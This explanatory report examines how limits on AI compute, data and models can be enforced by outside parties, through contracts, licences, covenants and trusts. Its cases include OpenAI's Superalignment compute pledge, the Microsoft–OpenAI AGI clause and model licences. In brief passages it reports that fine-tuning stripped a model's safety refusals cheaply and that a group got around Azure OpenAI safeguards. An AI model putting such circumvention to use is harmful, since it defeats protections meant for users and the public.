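# Third-party enforcement of long-term use restrictions on AI training compute, data and models

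## What a long-term use restriction consists of

A use restriction is a binding limit on what someone may do with computing hardware, data or an AI model that they own or control. For example, a hospital might share patient records only for cancer research, or a funder might pay for a cluster of chips on the condition that it is not used for military work. Such limits are easier to agree on than to keep for decades, because managers leave, companies change owners, and a ban that cost the company nothing at first may later block a profitable product. One way to address this is third-party enforcement, which gives someone outside the agreement, such as a trust, a charity or a public official, the legal right to make the developer comply. Lawyers developed most of the tools for this for land, charities and companies, and it is still unclear how well they fit AI.

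The restricted party is the developer, owner or user whose conduct the limit governs. The holder is the party with the legal right to enforce the limit. A third-party enforcer is a holder that is neither the restricted party nor its commercial partner in the deal.

### A compute promise that nobody held

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team that was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) opens with a promise of "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" (compute means computing hardware and the work it does). Later in the post, OpenAI worded the promise slightly differently, saying that the 20% would go to the problem of aligning superintelligence over the next four years and that it expected many teams to contribute.

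Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, all of whom said that it never got anything close to 20%. The team's share came out of the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. When the team asked for extra graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) between budgets, executives routinely refused. Five of the sources said that the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said that it went back to the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

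The team could not easily have proved a breach even with the numbers, because, according to one of Kahn's sources, nobody ever told it how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given alignment research very little until mid-2026 and still kept its promise.

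OpenAI later changed how it worded the commitment. In a US Senate letter (2024), Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour the commitment, what steps it was taking, and, if it did not plan to, what percentage safety research was actually getting. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years. In a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024), Altman described the commitment more broadly, as at least 20% of "the computing resources" for "safety efforts across the entire company".

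Altman's wording leaves out "secured to date", so a reader could take him to be promising a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, when the 2023 promise covered a fixed stock that would not grow as the company bought more chips. It also widens the purpose from superintelligence alignment to safety in general. OpenAI has a fair point on the second change, since the original post expected many teams to contribute. But the same post described the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT, which makes it hard to believe that the 20% was always meant to cover that work too.

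A different 20% figure has since added to the confusion. In August 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new system for detecting dangerous behaviour in OpenAI's models uses about 20% extra computing. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* pointed out that this percentage is relative to the work being monitored, not to all of OpenAI's GPUs. The system adds 20 units of computing for every 100 it monitors, which is a sixth of the combined total, and only where the monitors run. Such monitoring seems a poor fit for the 2023 promise, which was about research, but OpenAI could argue that it counts under Altman's 2024 wording. The four years run until July 2027, so on the most generous reading the company still has time to deliver.

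### Compute, data and models

A restriction on compute can limit who uses a set of chips, what they use them for, or how much computing goes into one model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP because the abbreviations look alike. A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a rule applies or a training run is forbidden. OpenAI's pledge set a minimum amount of compute for one purpose, while most proposals for restricting compute set a maximum.

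Restrictions on data limit which models a developer may train on a collection of text, images or records. Unlike chips, data can be copied perfectly and at almost no cost, so a developer can return a dataset and still have a copy. A model trained on the data also retains some of the information in it after the developer deletes the dataset.

The last item in the chain is the trained model, which consists mostly of its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and gives customers access over a network can refuse customers, monitor for misuse and switch off accounts. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can still attach conditions to the download, but can't switch off a copy once someone has it.

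### The five parts

A long-term use restriction needs a term that someone can check, a binding instrument, a holder with standing to enforce it, a way to detect a breach, and a remedy. OpenAI's pledge had a weak term and no dependable version of the other four.

The term is the limit itself. "20% of the compute we've secured to date" gives a precise figure, but a working term would also have fixed the size of the stock in July 2023, the yearly schedule and the kinds of work that count. Vaguer commitments are common. In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people, with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as the main yardstick. It names no perplexity score at which a lab would have to stop. It also says that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control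 over its future, and invites every leading lab to commit to the same. Outsiders have no test for when a lab has surrendered control, and the lab probably doesn't either. "No training run above 10^26 operations" is a much cruder limit, but two people who had the facts would nearly always agree on whether a developer had broken it.

The instrument is the legal form that makes the term binding. A blog post rarely does this, because it usually gives no particular person a legal claim.

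Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. The Superalignment researchers most obviously lost out, but they were employees asking their managers for a budget, and a budget promise in a public announcement does not normally let an employee sue for GPUs. The five senators could embarrass the company with a letter, but a letter does not compel anyone to answer. For some promises, a public official can enforce the promise when the people affected cannot, as state attorneys general do for charities.

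Detection depends on a verifier, whoever checks compliance, who may or may not be the holder. In 2024 the facts came out only because insiders talked. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or their vested shares, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened departing staff with the loss of those shares if they criticised the company. A restriction that relies on leaks will work only when insiders are angry enough to take such risks.

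OpenAI has since made more regular arrangements, signing agreements in November 2026 with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent proof. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These are serious terms for a verifier, but they do not make Apollo a holder, because they give it no right to make OpenAI change course.

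The remedy is what the holder can obtain after showing a breach, such as a court order, money or the return of the chips. Without a remedy, the restricted party risks only its reputation, which is sometimes enough. When the news site Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, Altman said that he was embarrassed and that the company was fixing its paperwork. By August, without anyone having to sue, OpenAI had told the senators that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms unless they were mutual. Reputation seems to work best on promises that are easy to check. Every former employee with such an agreement could see whether OpenAI had released them from it, but nobody outside the company could count the Superalignment team's GPUs.

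### Pledge, contract, licence, covenant, trust

Five kinds of instrument come up again and again, and they differ mainly in who can complain.

- A pledge is a public statement of what a company will do, with little behind it except pressure from the press, politicians, staff and customers.
- A contract is an exchange of promises that the parties can enforce against each other, and that outsiders usually cannot.
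- A licence is permission to use something, given on conditions, so that a user who breaks the conditions risks losing the permission.
- A covenant is a formal promise to do or not do something, which in land law can bind later owners as well as the person who made it.
- A trust places property in the hands of trustees, who have a legal duty to use it for named people or for a stated purpose.

AI companies still rely heavily on pledges. On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. These layers are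 fairly thorough on detection. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* reports that it lacks the force of federal law, sets no penalties and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord and that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise. Unless a law or contract gives those people powers, they too will be verifiers at most.

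A pledge may narrow when it becomes a contract. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company would embed outside evaluators to report incidents and track safety practices, and that Altman said within hours that OpenAI would follow. The November agreements with Apollo and the other assessors came out of this period of promises. Zvi welcomes them, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to act, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The assessors now have signed terms instead of a social media post, but the terms are narrower, and the public, to whom Altman made his promise, is not a party to them.

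### A 20,000-chip example

The facts of the following case are invented, and kept simple so that each instrument can meet the same problem.

A foundation pays for 20,000 H100-class chips for an AI developer. The H100 is a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, and "H100-class" covers other chips of about the same performance. The developer owns the chips and runs them. In return it accepts three conditions, all of which last 25 years:

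1. It will carry out no training run above 10^26 operations, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.
2. It will use patient records only for medical models.
3. It will not allow any use in weapons.

The first condition restricts compute, the second restricts data, and the third covers both the chips and the models the developer trains on them. The developer is the restricted party. The two sides have agreed on these terms and the 25-year duration, but have not yet chosen the instrument, holder, verifier or remedy.

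## Contracts between developers, cloud providers and customers

The foundation and the developer would probably start with a contract. It needs no official approval, they can word it as they like, and the foundation can sue if the developer trains a model above 10^26 operations. Bringing in anyone else is harder because, under the doctrine of privity, a contract creates rights and duties only for the parties who made it. A patients' charity that learned of a misuse of the records could not sue, and a start-up that rented some of the chips from the developer would not be bound by the contract.

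### Bringing outsiders into a contract

Lawyers deal with the start-up through a flow-down clause, which requires a buyer or customer to impose the same restriction on the next one. The developer would promise to include the three conditions in every rental agreement it signs.

A supplier may be unable to enforce a promise that its buyer obtains from a later buyer, as the tyre maker Dunlop learned in 1915. Dunlop had sold tyres to a wholesaler, Dew, on terms that set a minimum price and required Dew to get the same promise from the shops it supplied. Dew got the promise from the department store Selfridge, which then sold below the minimum. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against Dunlop because Selfridge had made its bargain with Dew, and Dunlop had given Selfridge nothing in return for its promise.

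The law has since come to let some outsiders, called third-party beneficiaries, enforce contracts that others made. In England and Wales, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term confers a benefit on them, unless in the latter case it appears that the parties did not intend them to be able to enforce it. Either way, the contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. Many commercial contracts include a sentence excluding these rights. US courts similarly let intended beneficiaries sue, but not incidental ones, who merely happen to gain.

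When the parties can take away the outsider's right matters just as much for a restriction that should last 25 years. Under the 1999 Act they lose that power once the outsider has told the restricted party that it accepts the term, or has relied on it in a way that the restricted party knew about or should have foreseen. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, has a similar rule. In both systems the parties can write their own rule instead. The foundation should therefore name the patients' charity in the contract, give it a right to enforce the conditions, and state that nobody may change them without its consent. The flow-down clause should require every rental agreement to name the charity too, so that the charity can enforce the conditions against customers, as Dunlop could not against Selfridge.

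A right to sue is of little use to a charity that never learns of the breach. An audit right lets the holder, or an expert it sends, inspect records and premises. Its value depends on terms such as how often the auditor may inspect, how much notice the developer gets, which records the auditor may see and whether the auditor may share its findings.

A suspension right lets a supplier stop supplying without first going to court. It would be of little use to the foundation, which has already handed over the chips, though the foundation could keep some leverage by paying in instalments. A company that rents out chips by the hour has much more leverage, because the customer needs its service every day.

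### What a cloud provider can see and stop

Many AI developers rent at least part of their computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google. A provider's standard terms restrict everyone who trains a model on its servers. AWS's acceptable use policy, for example, forbids illegal or fraudulent activity, incitement to violence and attacks on other systems, but doesn't limit the size of a training run. If a customer breaks the agreement or poses a security risk, AWS may suspend the account as soon as it gives notice.

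The provider has also promised not to look at most of what it would need to see to enforce a use restriction. AWS agrees not to access customers' content except to run the service or comply with the law. It knows from billing how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long. This can put an upper limit on the size of a training run but reveals little about its purpose. Providers see more when a customer uses a ready-made model instead of renting only chips. Microsoft screens prompts and answers for abuse when customers use OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud platform, though it lets approved customers opt out of some of this screening.

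Microsoft ran into these limits in 2025. In May, after protests by employees, it said its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so it opened another review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told staff that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records and did not open the customer's content. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

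Microsoft could act without a court order once it had the facts, but it learned them because insiders had talked to journalists, much as in the case of OpenAI's compute pledge. The suspension covered only Microsoft's own cloud, and the Guardian's sources said that the unit planned to move the data to AWS.

### The limits that Microsoft and OpenAI set on each other

Contracts negotiated between AI companies can go much further than standard terms. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license only "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically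 valuable work". Once OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to its technology would end.

People could argue for years about whether a system fits that definition, and the companies later tried a profit threshold. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by the news site The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can at least assess that threshold, but it measures commercial success, so a very profitable chatbot might meet it even if a far more capable system that OpenAI chose not to sell did not.

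Microsoft had also accepted limits on its own work. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that the deal barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the size of any model it could train, measured by compute. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told them. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which also relies on The Information, reports that the bar would have lasted until 2030. Microsoft was the restricted party and OpenAI the holder. This was a privately agreed cap on training compute, of the kind the foundation wants.

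OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm, and The Decoder reports that Microsoft withheld it because it wanted the AGI clause gone. On October 28, 2025, the two companies announced a compromise. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration of AGI, compute thresholds would apply to the resulting models. OpenAI gave no figure for these thresholds, saying only that they were "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today".

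The compromise also made a declaration of AGI matter much less. Before October, a declaration could have cut Microsoft off. Afterwards, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A verified declaration would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 anyway.

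OpenAI described the panel's job as checking declarations that OpenAI itself had made. OpenAI mentioned no power for the panel to open an inquiry if the company made no declaration, and did not give the panel a right to enforce anything.

Six months later, the companies changed the deal again. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell its products on any cloud. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both conclude from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer has any effect. They are almost certainly right, because exclusivity and revenue share were the main terms that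 still depended on AGI. OpenAI did not mention Microsoft's access to its research methods, so the panel could in theory still have a question to answer about that access.

| | Before October 2025 | October 28, 2025 | April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Barred, reportedly until 2030 | Allowed, alone or with others | No change announced |
| Compute limit on Microsoft | Cap on any model it trained | Thresholds on models built with OpenAI's technology, until a declaration of AGI | Not mentioned |
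| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Ends at AGI | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |

### Whether the compute thresholds survived

The thresholds were in force until at least February 27, 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the terms announced in October had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Neither company appears to have said what happened to the thresholds in April.

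The thresholds may still apply. The companies called the April deal an amendment, and an amendment ordinarily leaves in place any terms it does not address. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to investors for the year to June, still refers to the October agreement as the one that extends the partnership. But the thresholds applied only until OpenAI declared AGI. If the companies scrapped the process for declaring it, the thresholds either ended too or lost their end date, and Microsoft had little reason to accept an indefinite cap while giving up its exclusive licence.

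Microsoft's later models do not settle the question. The company unveiled seven of its own in June 2026. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026) reports that it trained the main one, MAI-Thinking-1, from scratch, without refining it on the output of OpenAI's models. The October 2025 thresholds covered only models built with OpenAI's technology, so on the published terms Microsoft could have trained this one at any size. Ehsan's *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (2026) reports that Suleyman told staff in October 2026 that the company had beaten OpenAI's flagship with a quarter of the computing power. If so, even a cap that did apply might not have limited Microsoft for long.

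The thresholds have probably either lapsed or stopped mattering. Outsiders cannot tell which, because their values and the contract are secret. If Microsoft had trained a model above the threshold in the spring of 2026, only OpenAI would have had grounds to object, and it could have chosen not to without telling anyone.

### Release by agreement

The parties to a contract can normally change or cancel it whenever they all agree. No outsider is known to have held any right under the Microsoft and OpenAI contract, so nobody else had to consent when the companies loosened the compute cap or dropped the AGI clause. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the clause would have denied Microsoft, its largest investor, access to AGI. But the contract gave no charity, regulator or trustee the job of representing the public.

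The companies then traded these restrictions for other concessions. Microsoft used its veto over the restructuring to weaken the AGI clause. The April talks began because OpenAI wanted to sell through AWS and Microsoft feared that this would violate the Azure contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes personally. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity and in return stopped paying a revenue share on OpenAI products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). HotHardware reports that OpenAI's own payments are capped at $38 billion and estimates that the cap saves OpenAI $97 billion, sums that made the AGI clause a minor part of the deal.

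A commercial partner also has reasons not to enforce the rights it keeps. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI, of which it owned about a quarter. When OpenAI made its deal with AWS, Foley writes, Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing it but took no legal action. Suing would have risked a relationship worth far more than the breach.

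Some of these changes were sensible, and private renegotiation is often legitimate. In 2019 OpenAI was a small laboratory that needed one large backer. By 2026 it was buying computing from several providers, and exclusivity with Azure no longer suited it. The AGI clause depended on a definition that the companies had struggled to make usable, and a lawsuit over whether some model was AGI might have gone on for years without making anyone safer. A cap on a rival's training runs does not obviously serve the public either. The old bar on Microsoft's research kept a well-funded competitor out of the market, and HotHardware expects customers to benefit now that the bar has been lifted. The foundation's contract could need the same flexibility, since a 10^26 limit that seems sensible at signing may look pointless 20 years later.

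That is a good argument for letting restrictions change, but not for letting the two companies decide alone. Their interests overlapped in April, and neither had much reason to ask whether the change would hurt anyone else. If the foundation's contract requires the charity's consent, the parties can still raise the 10^26 limit by persuading the charity that the limit is obsolete. They would lose only the ability to give up the limit in exchange for a better price on something else.

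### Google's promise to DeepMind

A restricted party can also absorb the holder of the restriction. When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly required that nobody use the company's technology for military or surveillance purposes. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board. Neither company has published the contract, so its exact wording is unknown.

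If the condition was binding, the right to enforce it most likely belonged to those who sold the company. The founders among them became Google employees. DeepMind itself became a subsidiary whose directors Google could replace, and subsidiaries do not normally sue their parents. Suleyman, one of the founders, now runs AI at Microsoft and would have little practical means of policing Google even if he still had the right.

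Google made a separate, public promise in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Its AI Principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In 2024, Time magazine reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter objecting to Google's military contracts. They asked management to investigate whether military customers were using DeepMind's technology, cut off any that were, and create a body to prevent such use in future. That body would have been close to a third-party enforcer if it had been given rights of its own.

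In February 2025 Google removed the list of banned applications from its 2018 AI principles. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and head, defended the new version in a blog post with another Google executive, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Google could make the change alone, with no duty to explain it, because the list was only a pledge. It has not said what became of the 2014 condition, which may still exist on paper with nobody able to enforce it.

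### A customer stronger than the supplier

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reverses the usual positions, because Anthropic wanted to restrict its customer, the US government. It sought assurances that the government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. The label can shut a company out of defence work.

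Anthropic challenged the designation in court and has had mixed results, partly because the government relied on more than one law. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

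The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is a problem for use restrictions, because suppliers enforce them by keeping some control over the product, such as by training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring for misuse or cutting off accounts. From a military customer's perspective, a supplier that can do any of this can also do it during an operation, so better enforcement gives the customer a stronger reason to treat the supplier as a danger.

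The Pentagon has a fair point that elected governments, not software companies, should decide how a country defends itself, but it could have acted on that by buying from someone else. Instead, the designation penalised the company for the terms it had asked for, which is roughly what the California court objected to. Smaller suppliers will have noticed, and many could not afford two lawsuits against the government.

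Even if the Pentagon had signed, the restriction would have been hard to enforce. US courts are reluctant to treat members of the public as intended beneficiaries of a government contract, so Americans who suspected illegal surveillance would probably have had no claim under it. Anthropic itself would have had to sue one of the most powerful customers in the world over secret operations it could not see.

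## Licences attached to released models and datasets

Contracts leave a large gap once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. If the developer in the 20,000-chip example trained a medical model and posted the weights online, thousands of copies might within days be on computers it knows nothing about. Developers usually try to control such copies with a licence.

### What copyright adds

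A licence is strongest when it permits something the law would otherwise forbid. Copyright law forbids copying a protected work without the owner's permission, so a user who breaks the owner's conditions may infringe copyright even without having signed anything. Someone who copies the work from a file-sharing site infringes without ever having seen the licence.

Copyright also brings stronger remedies than contract does. A US court can order an infringer to stop and can award statutory damages without proof of loss. These run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, though the owner must normally have registered the work beforehand. For a breach of contract, a court normally awards only what the other side lost. If someone uses a free model to harass a neighbour, the company that released the model has lost almost nothing.

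Even where copyright applies, breaking a licence condition is not always infringement. In 2010 a US appeals court ruled that players of the online game World of Warcraft who broke its terms by letting a program play for them had breached a contract but not infringed copyright. The court reasoned that the rule against such programs had nothing to do with copying or any other right that copyright reserves to the owner. A court might well reach the same conclusion about a ban on using a model for harassment.

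### Whether anyone owns the weights

It is unclear whether model developers have any copyright to license. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that developers mostly don't, at least in the United States.

Henderson and Lemley first question whether copyright covers model weights. US copyright protects expression but not procedures, and the weights are in effect a procedure, a long list of numbers for turning inputs into outputs. It is also hard to name a human author, because training starts from random numbers and adjusts them automatically. A developer could reply that its staff chose the data and the training method, much as a photographer chooses the subject and the light. No test case had settled the question when Henderson and Lemley wrote.

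Developers have little more to own in the rest of an AI system. Most companies claim no rights in what their models write, and Henderson and Lemley think they probably couldn't under current law. The training data comes largely from the internet and belongs to other people. Copyright may cover the software that runs a model, but anyone with the weights can usually write a replacement.

If there is no copyright, the licence has to work as an ordinary contract, which binds only those who dealt with the developer. Someone who agreed to the terms can post a model's answers online, and a competitor who never agreed to them can then train on those answers.

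Even a user who did agree may have a defence of pre-emption. The US Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and contract claims arise under state law. A claim normally survives if it depends on an extra element beyond copying, but courts disagree about whether a contractual promise is enough. In 1996 an appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence on a CD-ROM of telephone listings, which copyright did not protect, reasoning that a contract affects only its parties while copyright affects everyone. In 2022 an appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying lyrics from its pages, because the claim was in substance about copying.

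Many AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on the companies' outputs, a ban that closely resembles Genius's terms. Henderson and Lemley expect such bans to do worse in court than limits on harmful use, partly because they may also violate antitrust law. A ban on harassment is more likely to be enforced, since it restricts what someone does with a model rather than whether they copy it.

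Henderson and Lemley find that two federal statutes do little to fill the gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to computers, but people who download weights run them on their own machines. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, which is of little use for weights that have no lock and perhaps no copyright. Both statutes are more useful when someone breaks into a hosted service. In December 2024 Microsoft relied on both when it sued a group that it accused of using stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI service.

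The argument is specific to the United States. In 2015 the European Union's highest court considered the website terms of the airline Ryanair, which barred others from taking its flight data for commercial use. It held that EU database law does not stop a company from using a contract to restrict the use of a database that has no copyright or similar protection. A European licensor may therefore keep a claim that an American one would lose, though still only against people who agreed to the terms.

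US copyright does not cover the facts in a dataset, such as blood-pressure readings, although it can cover an original selection or arrangement of them. An open download with a "medical research only" label would therefore be a weak way to enforce the foundation's second condition. It would be safer to follow the keepers of MIMIC, a widely used American database of hospital records, who make each researcher apply for access and sign an agreement.

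### No lawsuits over use terms

Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had sued for damages or an injunction over its use terms. Their article appeared in June 2025, so a creator could have sued since then.

Companies had taken smaller steps. OpenAI closed the account of a developer who had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate. When copies of Meta's Llama model spread online without permission, Meta sent DMCA takedown requests to sites hosting them. Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the requests.

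Model creators had good cases for enforcing their licences. People were using open image models to make fake sexual images of real people, which breached almost every such model's licence. San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of websites that offered this, but the model creators sued nobody. Henderson and Lemley don't think cost explains the lack of lawsuits, because the creators are some of the largest companies in the world.

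They suspect that the companies doubt they would win, which seems plausible. A company might also reasonably avoid testing a clause it thinks is only fairly strong, because an untested clause deters some users and a court defeat would end that. But the companies may also not care enough to sue. Suing a stranger over fake images would cost money and draw attention to the company's own part in them.

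### Licences that restrict behaviour

A behavioural-use clause in a licence bans particular uses of a model, such as harassment or disinformation. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. In 2022, the BigScience research collaboration released its language model BLOOM under one of these licences, and the makers of Stable Diffusion did the same with their image generator. Meta and Google put similar bans for their Llama and Gemma models in separate policies that users must accept.

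The licences' wording differs in ways that would matter in court. The BigScience licence forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Meta's policy also forbids promoting or facilitating harassment, and Google's forbids generating content that may promote harm to individuals or groups. Some clauses are so broad that they prohibit uses most people would welcome. The Stable Diffusion licence forbids providing medical advice or interpreting medical results, so a developer that built on a model with the same clause might break the licence by pursuing the foundation's medical purpose.

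McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined 1,704,180 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and found that almost 650,000 had a licence. RAIL-type licences accounted for 12.1% and ordinary open-source licences, which do not restrict uses, for 61.5%. These must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5% of all the models would be more than the number with any licence. About 78,000 models therefore had behavioural clauses, under 5% of those examined.

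Adoption is growing, according to McDuff and colleagues. The number of models with use restrictions in their licences has grown, but it is less clear whether their share has. McDuff and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which that share rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. Unless the two studies counted differently, the share has since fallen.

About a million models had no licence. Their users have no permission to copy the weights if copyright covers them, but can do what they like with them if it doesn't.

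The team also ran a website where people could build their own RAIL licence from 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025 visitors made 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. Research-only licences were the most popular type. Clauses against disinformation were among the most often chosen, while fewer people chose clauses about warfare, injury or death. McDuff and colleagues think users saw these harms as unlikely results of a text model, and expect this view to change as AI moves into robots. A standard licence may therefore not contain the foundation's ban on weapons unless someone adds it.

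McDuff and colleagues' main complaint is that nobody has good tools for checking whether users follow the licences. Software can detect that a project contains a licensed model, but not what the project's owner does with it. Large companies may have the staff to investigate, but a university group that released a model probably doesn't. McDuff and colleagues favour better ways of tracing models and their outputs, along with public channels for reporting violations. They worry that otherwise people will grow cynical about the licences. Some already are, which seems reasonable on the evidence so far.

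### After someone fine-tunes the model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small amount of data for a particular task. It can add skills, but it can also remove a model's built-in refusals. Henderson and Lemley cite experiments in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to strip the safeguards from a version of ChatGPT for less than a dollar. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor fine-tuning, so the licence may be the only restriction left.

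Most behavioural-use licences contain a flow-down clause. The licence for Stable Diffusion, for example, requires anyone who passes on the model or a modified version to include the same use restrictions in their own licence terms.

Suppose the foundation's developer releases its medical model with a ban on weapons use. A start-up fine-tunes the model and posts the new version without the ban, and an arms maker downloads it from the start-up. If copyright protects the weights, the start-up could not grant permission it did not have, so the developer can sue the arms maker for copying without a valid licence. If it doesn't, the developer can sue only the start-up, because the arms maker never agreed to the ban.

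Even if the start-up had kept the ban, the arms maker would have made its promise to the start-up. The developer would then be in the same position as Dunlop, which could not enforce Selfridge's promise to a wholesaler. The foundation's position would be weaker still, because it isn't even the licensor. Naming the patients' charity in every licence, as in the rental agreements, helps only while each distributor in the chain complies, and the distributor most worth suing is one that has not complied.

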